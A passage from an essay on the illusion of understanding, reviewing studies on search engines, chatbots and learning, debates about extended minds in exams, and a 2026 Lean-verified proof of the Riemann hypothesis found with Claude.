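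In the first experiment in Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), 69 people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 2.42 if scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 if scientists didn't. The next experiment, with 106 people, added a version in which scientists understood the phenomenon but had to keep the explanation secret for the government. Ratings averaged 1.93 when the explanation was available, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when there wasn't one.

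Sloman and Rabb then tried to rule out other explanations. People might feel social pressure to say they understand something that experts understand, or they might be rating how easy it is to understand. But in an experiment with 244 people, describing the phenomena as easy or hard to understand didn't change the effect. In the last experiment, the researchers reminded 257 people that a description is not an explanation, and the averages were still 2.10 and 1.90.

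These differences are small and near the bottom of the scale. Participants in these experiments felt, at most, slightly less ignorant because a geologist understood glowing rocks, and hardly any believed that they understood the rocks too.

It is also unclear whether people rate their own understanding higher when they hear that experts understand something, or lower when they hear that experts don't. Sloman and Rabb had no comparison group that heard nothing about experts. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020), in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, added one in a study of Chinese students. They predicted that students who heard nothing would give ratings as low as those who heard that experts didn't understand. Among the 213 students in the main analysis, the average rating was 2.78 with no information, 2.88 when experts understood and 2.60 when they didn't. Only the drop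 from 2.78 to 2.60 was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that experts' ignorance may lower people's ratings, but they couldn't rule out that experts' understanding also raises them. The students had also answered faster than the researchers hoped, which suggests that some weren't paying much attention.

*The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* reports a larger test, with three experiments and 1,080 people. People's ratings of their own understanding fell when they were told that experts didn't understand something. When they were told that experts did understand it, their ratings were no higher than when they were told nothing about experts. The result was the same for invented phenomena and public policies.

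A fall in ratings may be reasonable, since someone who has a hunch about why the rock glows has good reason to doubt it on learning that geologists are stumped. But people who hear nothing about experts may also assume that somebody can explain the rock, and their ratings would then already include any boost from that belief. The new experiments therefore remove the best evidence for the boost without ruling it out.

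The result of the secrecy experiment is harder to explain as a sensible response to experts' ignorance, because the scientists understood the rock whether or not they could talk about it. This is the most direct evidence that access matters, but the difference was 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, and government secrecy might have made the rock seem more mysterious.

### After a Google search

The evidence from search engines is stronger. In nine experiments published in 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some people look up explanations online, such as how a zipper works. They then asked everyone how well they could answer unrelated questions, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The people who had searched rated themselves higher than those who had not.

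Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching, so searching itself raised their confidence.

Adrian Ward, a marketing researcher at the University of Texas, reports eight experiments with 1,917 people in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021). In some of them, people answered ten general knowledge questions, either on their own or with Google, and then predicted how they would do on another test without outside sources. Those who had used Google expected to do better but did not score higher, according to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*.

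Speed seems to be part of the reason. *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, an account from Ward's business school, Texas McCombs, describes a version of Google that delayed its results by 25 seconds. People who used it became no more confident in their own knowledge. Ward attributes this to the speed of ordinary Google, which leaves people no time to notice whether they knew the answer.

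He also had people answer 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia, then showed them those questions mixed with 20 new ones and asked where each answer had come from. The Google users were more likely to credit themselves with answers they had found online. Wikipedia gives the same answers with more surrounding text, which may help people remember that they looked something up.

Losing track of the source makes it harder to notice when a tool is wrong. If people remember reading a fact on a doubtful website, they can check it, but they have less reason to check something they think they have always known. Easy access and automatic endorsement, two of Clark and Chalmers' conditions for an extended belief, would probably also make people forget that they used a tool.

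An older and more famous study, *Google Effects on Memory*, published by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner in *Science* in 2011, has weaker support. In one of its experiments, hard questions seemed to make people think of computers. In others, people remembered less of what they expected a computer to save for them. FORRT's record of replication attempts, also titled *Google Effects on Memory*, lists a failed replication by Camerer and colleagues in 2018. Their results pointed in the same direction as the original but were far from statistically significant (p = 0.45 with all the data combined). According to a news feature in *Nature*, they were trying to replicate the experiment with hard questions, and a second team also failed to replicate it. Sparrow has argued that the different results can be explained.

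The saving effect has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered deleted information better than saved information, but only after a practice round had shown them that the computer saved files reliably. It is reasonable to put less effort into remembering information that will remain available. But these findings are about memory, and a person who forgets a fact because it is on file may still know that they have forgotten it. Ward's results are more relevant here because his participants misjudged what they knew.

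### What people may mean by "I can explain it"

The ratings may be accurate reports of what people can do with a tool. A cook who says she can make a Thai curry isn't wrong just because she needs the recipe. Someone who says he can explain tornadoes may likewise mean that he could do it with his phone, which he usually has. If so, psychologists are marking people down for not being able to explain things without a tool.

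People may also be rating how well they can use a device rather than how well they can explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a person who rates their understanding of a zipper highly may be thinking of their ability to do one up. Rozenblit and Keil trained participants to use the rating scale, which makes this misreading less likely in their study but may not have prevented it entirely.

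The charitable reading fits the search studies less well. Ward told people that they would have no outside sources on the second test, and the Google users still expected to do better. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* discusses whether online facts can count as extended beliefs, but even if they can, these people were wrong about their own scores. Fisher, Goddu and Keil also showed people images of brains with varying activity and asked which would look most like their own brain while answering questions. People who had searched chose images of more active brains, which suggests that they were thinking of knowledge in their heads. Ward tested factual knowledge, though, so the results don't show how well people would have predicted their ability to explain something.

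Many everyday claims to understand something may still be about the person and their phone together. Even then, the claims can be false, because a person can have an explanation without being able to use it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of how an AI system made its decisions. They felt they understood the system but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to oversee an AI system by reading explanations of it.

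*Too humble for words* raises a philosophical objection to exercises that try to make people humbler by showing them that they can't explain something. It argues that people rely on the community's knowledge without noticing how much, and that these exercises can lower their confidence too far. This seems right for beliefs. Failing to explain how a vaccine works gives someone no reason to doubt vaccines, and they may have excellent grounds for trusting the people who do understand them. But those grounds support the belief that vaccines work, not a claim to understand how. Daniel has similar grounds for believing his answer about mortgages, so he can stay confident in it while giving up the claim to understand it.

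None of the experiments shows that people can't understand things with tools. In most of them, researchers give people access to an explanation and ask how well they feel they understand. By contrast, Barbara, the engineer who needs a pen to explain Dutch roll, shows that she understands it by working out what swept wings would do. Rozenblit and Keil's participants also had something to write with. Writing helped reveal the gaps in their understanding because they had to work out for themselves how the parts of the zipper fit together.

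### Students with chatbots

A language model explains things in finished sentences, which may make it even easier for users to mistake the explanation for their own. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three alternatives. Each of 85 people at European universities used one of the four to study an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. People who used the standard chatbot felt they understood well, but according to the tests they learned the least.

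One alternative offered guided hints and produced the largest learning gains without a matching rise in frustration. Another, based on explanations from the user's "future self", took more mental effort but brought people's sense of their understanding closest to their results. These findings fit the idea that people judge their own understanding more accurately when they have to do some of the explaining. But each of the four groups had only about 21 people, and some differences were marginal after correction for multiple comparisons.

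Other recent studies are more reassuring. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, with or without permission to use AI. Afterward, the students estimated how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their scores on tests taken without it. The average estimate among students who had been allowed AI was close to the measured effect, while the others expected too much. Using AI may have corrected the first group's expectations. However, a group's average can be accurate even if many members are badly wrong in opposite directions, and a student can be right about how much AI helped but still overestimate how much they know.

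*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that knowledge workers' ratings of what they knew about machine learning correlated with their test scores, at 0.71 for general machine learning and 0.6 for language models. People who rated themselves higher tended to know more, but the correlations would have been just as high if everyone had overrated themselves by the same amount. The ratings also didn't help predict who would gain most from learning with AI.

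*Althea* (2026), a study of fact-checking, suggests that the extra confidence people get from using chatbots may not last. The study asked 961 people to judge whether claims were true. Those who used either of two chatbots rated their confidence at about 4.4 on average, compared with about 3.8 for a control group. By a follow-up session, their confidence had dropped to about 3.75, slightly below the control group's, and their accuracy had fallen too. They were still right about 58 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the control group, so they were not overconfident by comparison.

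The people in *Althea* who had searched for evidence themselves did best at the follow-up, answering correctly 77 percent of the time. They were also the most confident, with an average of 4.3. We would expect this if searching had taught them how to judge a claim. But fewer than half of them came back, compared with at least two thirds of every other group, and those who did may have been the most motivated.

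These studies don't support a general rule that language models make people overconfident. The effect seems to depend on the task and on what the researchers ask people to judge. A student's report that a chatbot's explanation "made sense" is still weak evidence of understanding, because users of the standard chatbot in Eleftheriou and colleagues' study would probably have said the same.

### Scientists and their explanations

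In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* that even scientists risk believing they understand more about the world than they do when they use AI tools. They also warned that researchers could come to favour the questions that AI handles well and mistake those for all the questions worth asking.

The worry is older than language models. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that Rozenblit and Keil's illusion may affect scientists too. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) expect the illusion to worsen as outside information becomes easier to reach. People may think they know whatever they could get from a search engine or an AI, or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust its source. The search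 experiments make this prediction reasonable, but they tested members of the public answering general questions, not researchers working in their own fields.

*Scientific Misunderstanding* argues that Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil never define the illusion of understanding clearly enough and that their examples don't fit it. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, notes that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and doubts that scientists are therefore under an illusion. He is right that a scientist with an incomplete explanation is not under an illusion if she knows roughly where it stops. A chemist who can predict how a reaction will respond to heat, but says she can't explain the underlying quantum mechanics, has judged her own understanding correctly.

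Keil himself has argued that science can work even though individuals understand little. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), he describes laypeople's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and says scientists may not be so different. He attributes the success of science to the ways scientists learn to draw on understanding beyond their own. For example, a biologist can use a statistical method she can't derive herself, because a statistician can derive it and will object if she misuses it.

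That arrangement works only if somebody has the understanding the others rely on. Suppose the biologist and the statistician both get their explanation of a result from the same language model, and each assumes the other could defend it. Both may feel that the team understands the result, although neither can say what would have happened with a different dose or a larger sample. Asking each of them separately to explain the result might reveal the problem, but asking how well they understand it would not.

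Heck recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, and formal models, which force them to state exactly what they assume. Both can expose gaps in understanding that a fluent explanation would hide. To check for such a gap before running the next experiment, the biologist could close the language model and try to write down what its explanation implies about doubling the dose.

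## Learners tested after the chatbot is taken away

Researchers have run a similar check on students and programmers who learn with AI. In most of these studies, they randomly assigned some people to work with a chatbot and others to work without one, then gave everyone the same test with no AI. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able at the start, so a difference in their scores probably comes from the chatbot.

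In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes two things that such studies can measure: Y, the work a person produces with AI, such as a finished essay, and ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ and K₁ are what the person can do without AI before and after a period of using it, including what they remember later and can apply to new problems. Y can rise even if using a chatbot such as ChatGPT leaves ΔK at zero or below. Chatbot companies can see Y in millions of conversations, but their records don't show ΔK.

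A test taken with the chatbot would measure what the person and the chatbot can do together, which may be all an employer wants to know if the chatbot will always be available. But it might not distinguish people who had learned the subject from people who hadn't, just as it might not distinguish Ruth from Daniel.

### Maths practice with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students in grades nine to eleven at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute sessions.

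In the first part of each session, the students solved practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group also had a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. Another had a tutor, built on the same model with advice from teachers, that gave hints but not the answer. The rest had no AI. In the second part, everyone took an exam without AI, notes or textbook.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that during practice, students with the plain chatbot solved 48 percent more problems correctly than students without AI, and students with the restricted tutor solved 127 percent more. On the exam, the tutor group scored about the same as the students without AI, and the plain chatbot group scored 17 percent lower.

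The practice phase was in effect an aided test, and it predicted exam results poorly. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought that both AI groups were ahead, but in the exam the tutor group's lead disappeared and the plain chatbot group did worse than the students who had practised alone. The plain chatbot group seems to have learned less from the practice, rather than forgotten maths they once knew in the way that the airline pilots had lost some of their navigation skills.

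Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor group's better exam results fit this explanation, because those students had to work out more of the answer themselves. But Fan points out that the researchers only assigned the chatbots and didn't control how students thought while using them. A student can read hints passively, or question a full solution line by line. Fan also warns that finding no detectable difference between the tutor group and the students without AI doesn't prove that the tutor did no harm.

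### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) set questions that were harder to answer by rote than those in a maths exam, which may reward a memorised procedure. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of them had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task.

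Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had to find errors, work out what pieces of code did and answer questions about the ideas behind the Trio library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because syntax mistakes are easy to correct with an AI query or a web search. They therefore assumed from the start that a programmer could leave syntax to a tool and still understand Trio.

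The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude and supported the research. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average AI user scored lower than roughly three quarters of the other group. With only 26 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large.

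The AI group did slightly better on the programming tasks. All of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time. They were also about two minutes faster on average, though not by a statistically significant margin. On the quiz, the AI group fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and learned from fixing them. If so, people who used the assistant missed some of the experience that would have helped them notice its mistakes.

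Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
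| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The two people with the highest average let the assistant write their code and then asked how it worked. Four others let it write their code without asking, and they averaged 39 percent, though the two groups' programs would have looked much alike. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the programmers without AI. Asking many questions did not help in itself, since the people with the lowest average made some of the most requests.

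These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant. Better programmers may ask better questions, and Anthropic says the comparison doesn't show that any way of working caused the higher scores. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. A newer, stronger model than GPT-4o would not have changed the tasks much, because GPT-4o could already do both.

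Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is more famous and has a similar structure, as Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Only 18 came back for the final session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Critics have objected to the small sample and the analysis of the recordings. Even if the analysis is sound, weaker brain activity during writing is evidence of less effort and doesn't show what the writers understood afterwards.

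### Learners who kept their gains

Some learners do better after using AI. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, studied 194 physics students at Harvard. Over two weeks, each student learned one of two topics, surface tension or fluid flow, from a specially designed AI tutor and the other in a class with experienced instructors. In the first version, the researchers reported that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. In the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), they wrote that students learned "significantly more in less time".

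Every student tried both methods, so the result can't be due to one group being better at physics. But the study compared AI with a class, not with students working alone, so it is evidence about how well AI can teach rather than about what people lose by relying on it.

Contractor and Reyes's trial with American undergraduates is closer to the Turkish one. According to Fan, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on supervised tests without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. As with the programmers, the students had chosen how to use the AI.

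Fan describes several other trials with mixed results:

- Yizhou Fan (a different Fan) and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved the essays of the people who used it, but made no detectable difference to what they learned or could apply elsewhere. The trial had 117 participants.
- Liu and colleagues, in trials with 1,222 people, found that AI improved immediate performance but lowered later scores without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.
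- Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.
- Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

In the last of these trials, the learners wrote the replies and the AI commented on them. Across the trials, learners tend to do better after losing the AI if they did the thinking themselves while they had it. We would expect this if understanding depends on who connects the principle to the case, but Fan calls it a strong candidate rather than an established fact, because no trial randomly assigned which learners did their own thinking.

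Meta-analyses haven't settled the question. Fan cites one by Deng and colleagues that found an average benefit from ChatGPT of 0.7 standard deviations. In mathematics education, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) found a benefit of 0.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.72, and evidence of substantial publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) found no significant differences by discipline, length of study or measurement tool. A positive average is hard to interpret if it combines work done with AI and tests taken without it. According to Fan, reviewers who separate the two describe the evidence as "short-term boost, uncertain transfer".

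It also matters whether a test is really unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of participants supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings.

The same problem may affect whole schools. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised ones, so a school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were learning more. The study can't prove that ChatGPT caused these changes, but FutureEd describes it as part of a growing body of evidence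 that students use AI to skip the work that leads to learning.

### Does the exam switch off part of the mind?

All these trials treat a test score earned without AI as the better measure of what someone has learned. A defender of the extended mind thesis could object that testing people without AI is like testing them with part of their brain switched off.

The objection is weak when applied to the trials. The Turkish students used their chatbot in only four sessions and the programmers used theirs for at most 35 minutes, whereas Otto relies on his notebook all the time. But the objection might apply to someone who has worked with the same AI tool every day for years.

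Wheeler (2011), in *Thinking Beyond the Brain*, defends letting learners use their technology in exams. He compares exams with swimming, whose governing body banned full-length swimsuits after the 2009 World Championships because the sport is supposed to depend on the athlete's own physical performance. A similar rule for exams would ban anything that helps the brain, but exams already allow pen and paper, and sometimes calculators. Anyone who wants to ban smartphones has to explain where to draw the line and why.

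One suggestion for exams is to allow natural aids and ban artificial ones, but Wheeler thinks that using technology to think is as natural for humans as digestion. Another is to allow a shared search engine but not a student's own phone, which holds information the student has organised. If the extended mind thesis is true, this second rule should be reversed, because exams are meant to test the student's mind, and the more closely a device fits its owner, the stronger the case for counting it as part of the owner's mind.

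Wheeler accepts that we may sometimes want to test the "naked brain", since a person whose mind sometimes extends into tools can also think without them. But he asks what purpose this would serve in a world where finding information quickly is arguably more useful than remembering it. He would rather schools focused on the person and the technology together, and taught the skills the brain needs to work as part of that combination.

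Even written exams let candidates use pen and paper, so "unaided" has to mean "without a particular tool", and the examiner has to choose which one. Barbara, the aeronautical engineer, understands Dutch roll but would do badly in an exam on it without pen and paper. Failing without a tool therefore doesn't show that the understanding was in the tool. To find out whether it was, an examiner should remove only the tools that could work out for the candidate how the principles apply to the case. Barbara would keep her pen, and a programmer could keep the manual for Trio but not an assistant that can explain the faulty code in the question.

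In his later chapter on Calvisius Sabinus, Wheeler considers someone who remembers where to find certain facts but not the facts themselves. If extended cognition is right, her device is part of her mind and she knows the facts even before she looks them up, whereas on the embedded view the device only supports her mind and she knows how to find them. An examiner should therefore describe a blank answer to a factual question differently depending on which view is right. The choice matters less for understanding, because understanding something takes more than having an explanation of it stored.

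The comparison with a brain injury gives even firm believers in extended minds a reason to test learners without the chatbot. Neurologists learn what a part of the brain does partly by studying what patients can no longer do after it is damaged. Similarly, if a chatbot is part of Daniel's mind, and without it he can still do the arithmetic but can no longer explain why a debt shrinks slowly, that is some evidence that the chatbot had been doing the explaining.

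### Danish exams with the internet

In *Distributed learning*, Heersmink and Knight (2018) take up Wheeler's suggestion and distinguish exams by their purpose. Students may use a tool as a crutch while they learn to do without it. In other cases, the tool counts as part of what the student knows, so examiners should leave it in place. Examiners can also remove such a tool to see how the student copes, which Heersmink and Knight compare to knocking down a bridge and watching how people try to get across.

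Their main example is Denmark, which let high-school students use the internet in exams, first in a pilot study and then more widely. Students could use most websites, but not ones that let them communicate with each other. In mathematics, they could find formulas and check their results on calculation websites. In Danish, they might have to interpret political speeches, documentaries and film clips they had not seen before. They still needed enough background knowledge to know what to look for.

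An exam that lets students use the internet but not message each other is a good test of understanding, because looking up a formula doesn't tell a student whether it fits the problem. But it works only if the internet can't answer the questions for them. A language model can choose the formula, apply it and explain the result, as a helpful classmate could. The reason for banning messages between students is therefore also a reason for banning the model, even if students use it every day and trust it completely.

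Heersmink and Knight also cite the psychologist David Perkins, who asked in 1993 why it should matter whether a student's ideas are in her head or her notebook, if she wrote them herself and can easily get at them. Perhaps it doesn't matter for notes she wrote herself, but a chatbot can supply an explanation she has never thought about.

Heersmink and Knight want schools to teach students which tools are reliable and why, so that they don't trust whatever they find. They repeat an example from Michael Lynch, who asked Google what happened to the dinosaurs. A creationist passage at the top of the results claimed that the Bible explains dinosaurs within "thousands of years of history". An exam with internet access could test whether students notice such an answer, which they would never see in an exam on paper.

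### Dana's organiser and Ava's chatbot

Caroline King and Karina Vold offer a moral reason to prefer the extended view. They discuss Dana, a student with a learning disability who plans and makes decisions with a graphic organiser, a chart for setting out ideas. They argue that on the embedded view, the chart gets some of the credit for her work, which makes her seem less capable than other students. On the extended view, the chart is part of her thinking and she gets full credit.

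In *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023) object that being kinder doesn't make a theory of the mind true. They add that the moral argument works only if needing help makes a person less worthy, which is the prejudice it was meant to oppose. Someone who rejects that prejudice can say that Dana relies on her chart without thinking any less of her.

They then introduce Ava, who has the same disability but asks ChatGPT to make all her plans and decisions. King and Vold's argument implies that the two students deserve the same credit if their tools are integrated closely enough with them. But Dana has to organise, update and interpret the information in her chart, while Ava hands over nearly all the work. Teachers need to know about this difference most, and calling both systems extended minds hides it.

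Cassinadri and Fasoli don't think that doing more in one's head is always better. Emma, a third student, refuses all help and plans badly. Surgeons and pilots who use checklists rely less on memory than colleagues who don't, and they make fewer mistakes. Knowing one's limits and choosing a suitable tool is also an ability, but an unaided exam can't measure it. Ava may have this ability, but that wouldn't show that she understands the plans she gets.

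This criticism doesn't weaken the case for fair exams. A student with dyslexia may need software that reads the questions aloud in a history exam, where it does none of the history for her. In a reading exam, the same software would do the reading that the exam is meant to test. Examiners can allow it in the first exam and forbid it in the second without deciding whether it is part of her mind.

### When the tool is missing or wrong

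The most familiar reason for testing people without a tool is that they may have to manage without it. That matters a great deal for a pilot whose flight computer fails, but less for an office worker who nearly always has a phone. Wheeler could reasonably reply that schools shouldn't plan everything around the chance that a device will stop working.

A stronger reason is that the tool may be wrong, which having it always available doesn't fix. Heersmink and Knight cite the philosopher Neil Levy's concern that people who rely on calculators and spellcheckers may lose the ability to calculate and spell, which matters because the tools are fallible. People can sometimes check one tool with another, but if two chatbots disagree about why a program crashes, somebody has to judge between them. The programmers who had learned Trio with AI were weakest at finding errors.

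Even so, an unaided test measures only indirectly whether someone can check a tool's answers. People can know a subject and still accept a wrong answer when a machine suggests it, as experienced radiologists did when reading mammograms. A more direct test would include the tool's answers, with some of them made wrong. Daniel's examiner could give him a calculator and two printed explanations of why a credit-card debt hardly shrinks, one of them false. The examiner could then ask which explanation he believes and what would happen if the interest rate halved.

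## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, a computer-checked proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was certainly correct, but mathematicians could not yet explain it. Their problem was almost the opposite of the one Daniel faces when a language model gives him a fluent but wrong explanation.

The hypothesis is about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, whose only factors are one and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula predicts how many there are up to any point. Below one million, it predicts about 78,628 primes and there are actually 78,498, an error of about 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the primes stay close to the predicted pattern, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. More exactly, the error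 can't grow much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. Below one million, the error can be about 550 at most.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis differently in 1859. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered $1 million for a solution, describes his version as saying that all the "non-obvious" zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, where s can be a complex number, and its zeros are the values of s that make the function equal zero. Each non-obvious zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. If the real part is 1/2, the wave grows like a square root. A zero with real part 0.7 would add a faster-growing wave that eventually dominated the others.

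Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November, having found it with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has checked both versions, as he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

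Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical prose. He said his draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, still far more than anyone will read.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check proofs. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by one of a fixed set of rules, from the axioms or from steps it has already accepted. Suppose a proof has established that the square of every even number is even, and that 6 is even. The kernel then accepts that 36 is even. If the next step is that 35 is even, the kernel rejects the proof.

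The kernel compares symbols with rules, like the man in the Chinese room, who doesn't need to know anything about restaurants. Claude may have reached one step by a clever analogy and another by trying hundreds of alternatives, but the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, so mathematicians can trust the proof without trusting Claude.

They do have to trust the checker. Breitner, one of Lean's developers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Lean's developers therefore recommend running important proofs through several checkers written by different programmers, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and a few turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. In response, Breitner created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false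 proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Con-leche and several other checkers accepted the Riemann proof. One of them, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to run their checks. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same output, so readers don't have to rely on Claude's report of the results.

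A person still has to make sure that the code proves the right theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the code also implies that 0³ + 0³ is different from 0³, which is false and so can't be proved. A more dangerous mistake would turn a hard theorem into an easy one that is true, because Lean would accept a proof of it without any sign that the author had meant something else.

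This problem occurs in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that the code for about 38 of the 290 did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. He also discusses a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones.

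The Riemann hypothesis is a much better case. Its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Anyone who can read that statement can therefore know what the theorem says without Claude's help.

### True, but why?

A mathematician who trusts the checkers knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, about as securely as anyone knows a theorem with a long proof. She can also accept the conclusions of the hundreds of results that, as Yates notes, mathematicians have proved on the condition that the hypothesis is true. Daniel's knowledge of mortgages is much less secure, since he got it from a model whose answer nobody had checked.

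The mathematician may still have no idea why the hypothesis is true. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Toon's mathematics pupil accepts each step of a proof because her teacher vouches for it. The mathematician relies on a computer, which is more reliable than the teacher, but she doesn't see why the steps follow any more than the pupil does.

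For the mortgage, we could test understanding by asking what would happen at a different interest rate. We can't vary a mathematical truth that way, but we can ask where its proof would fail for a slightly different function. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares much with the zeta function, including a similar symmetry, but has zeros in places the Riemann hypothesis rules out for the zeta function. Any correct proof of the hypothesis must therefore fail for their function. Number theorists have long known that this is roughly because the zeta function can be written as a product with one factor for each prime, and the other function can't. Someone who understands the new proof should be able to point to the step that uses this difference and explain how, which they couldn't do just from knowing that several checkers accepted the proof.

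Claude's understanding of the proof, if it has any, gives the mathematician no understanding of her own, and her knowledge that the theorem is true doesn't depend on it. Even Alpöge's position is mixed. He had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. Then, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He has said that he is not an expert in some of the mathematics used in the rest of the argument.

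### Four colours and a Martian

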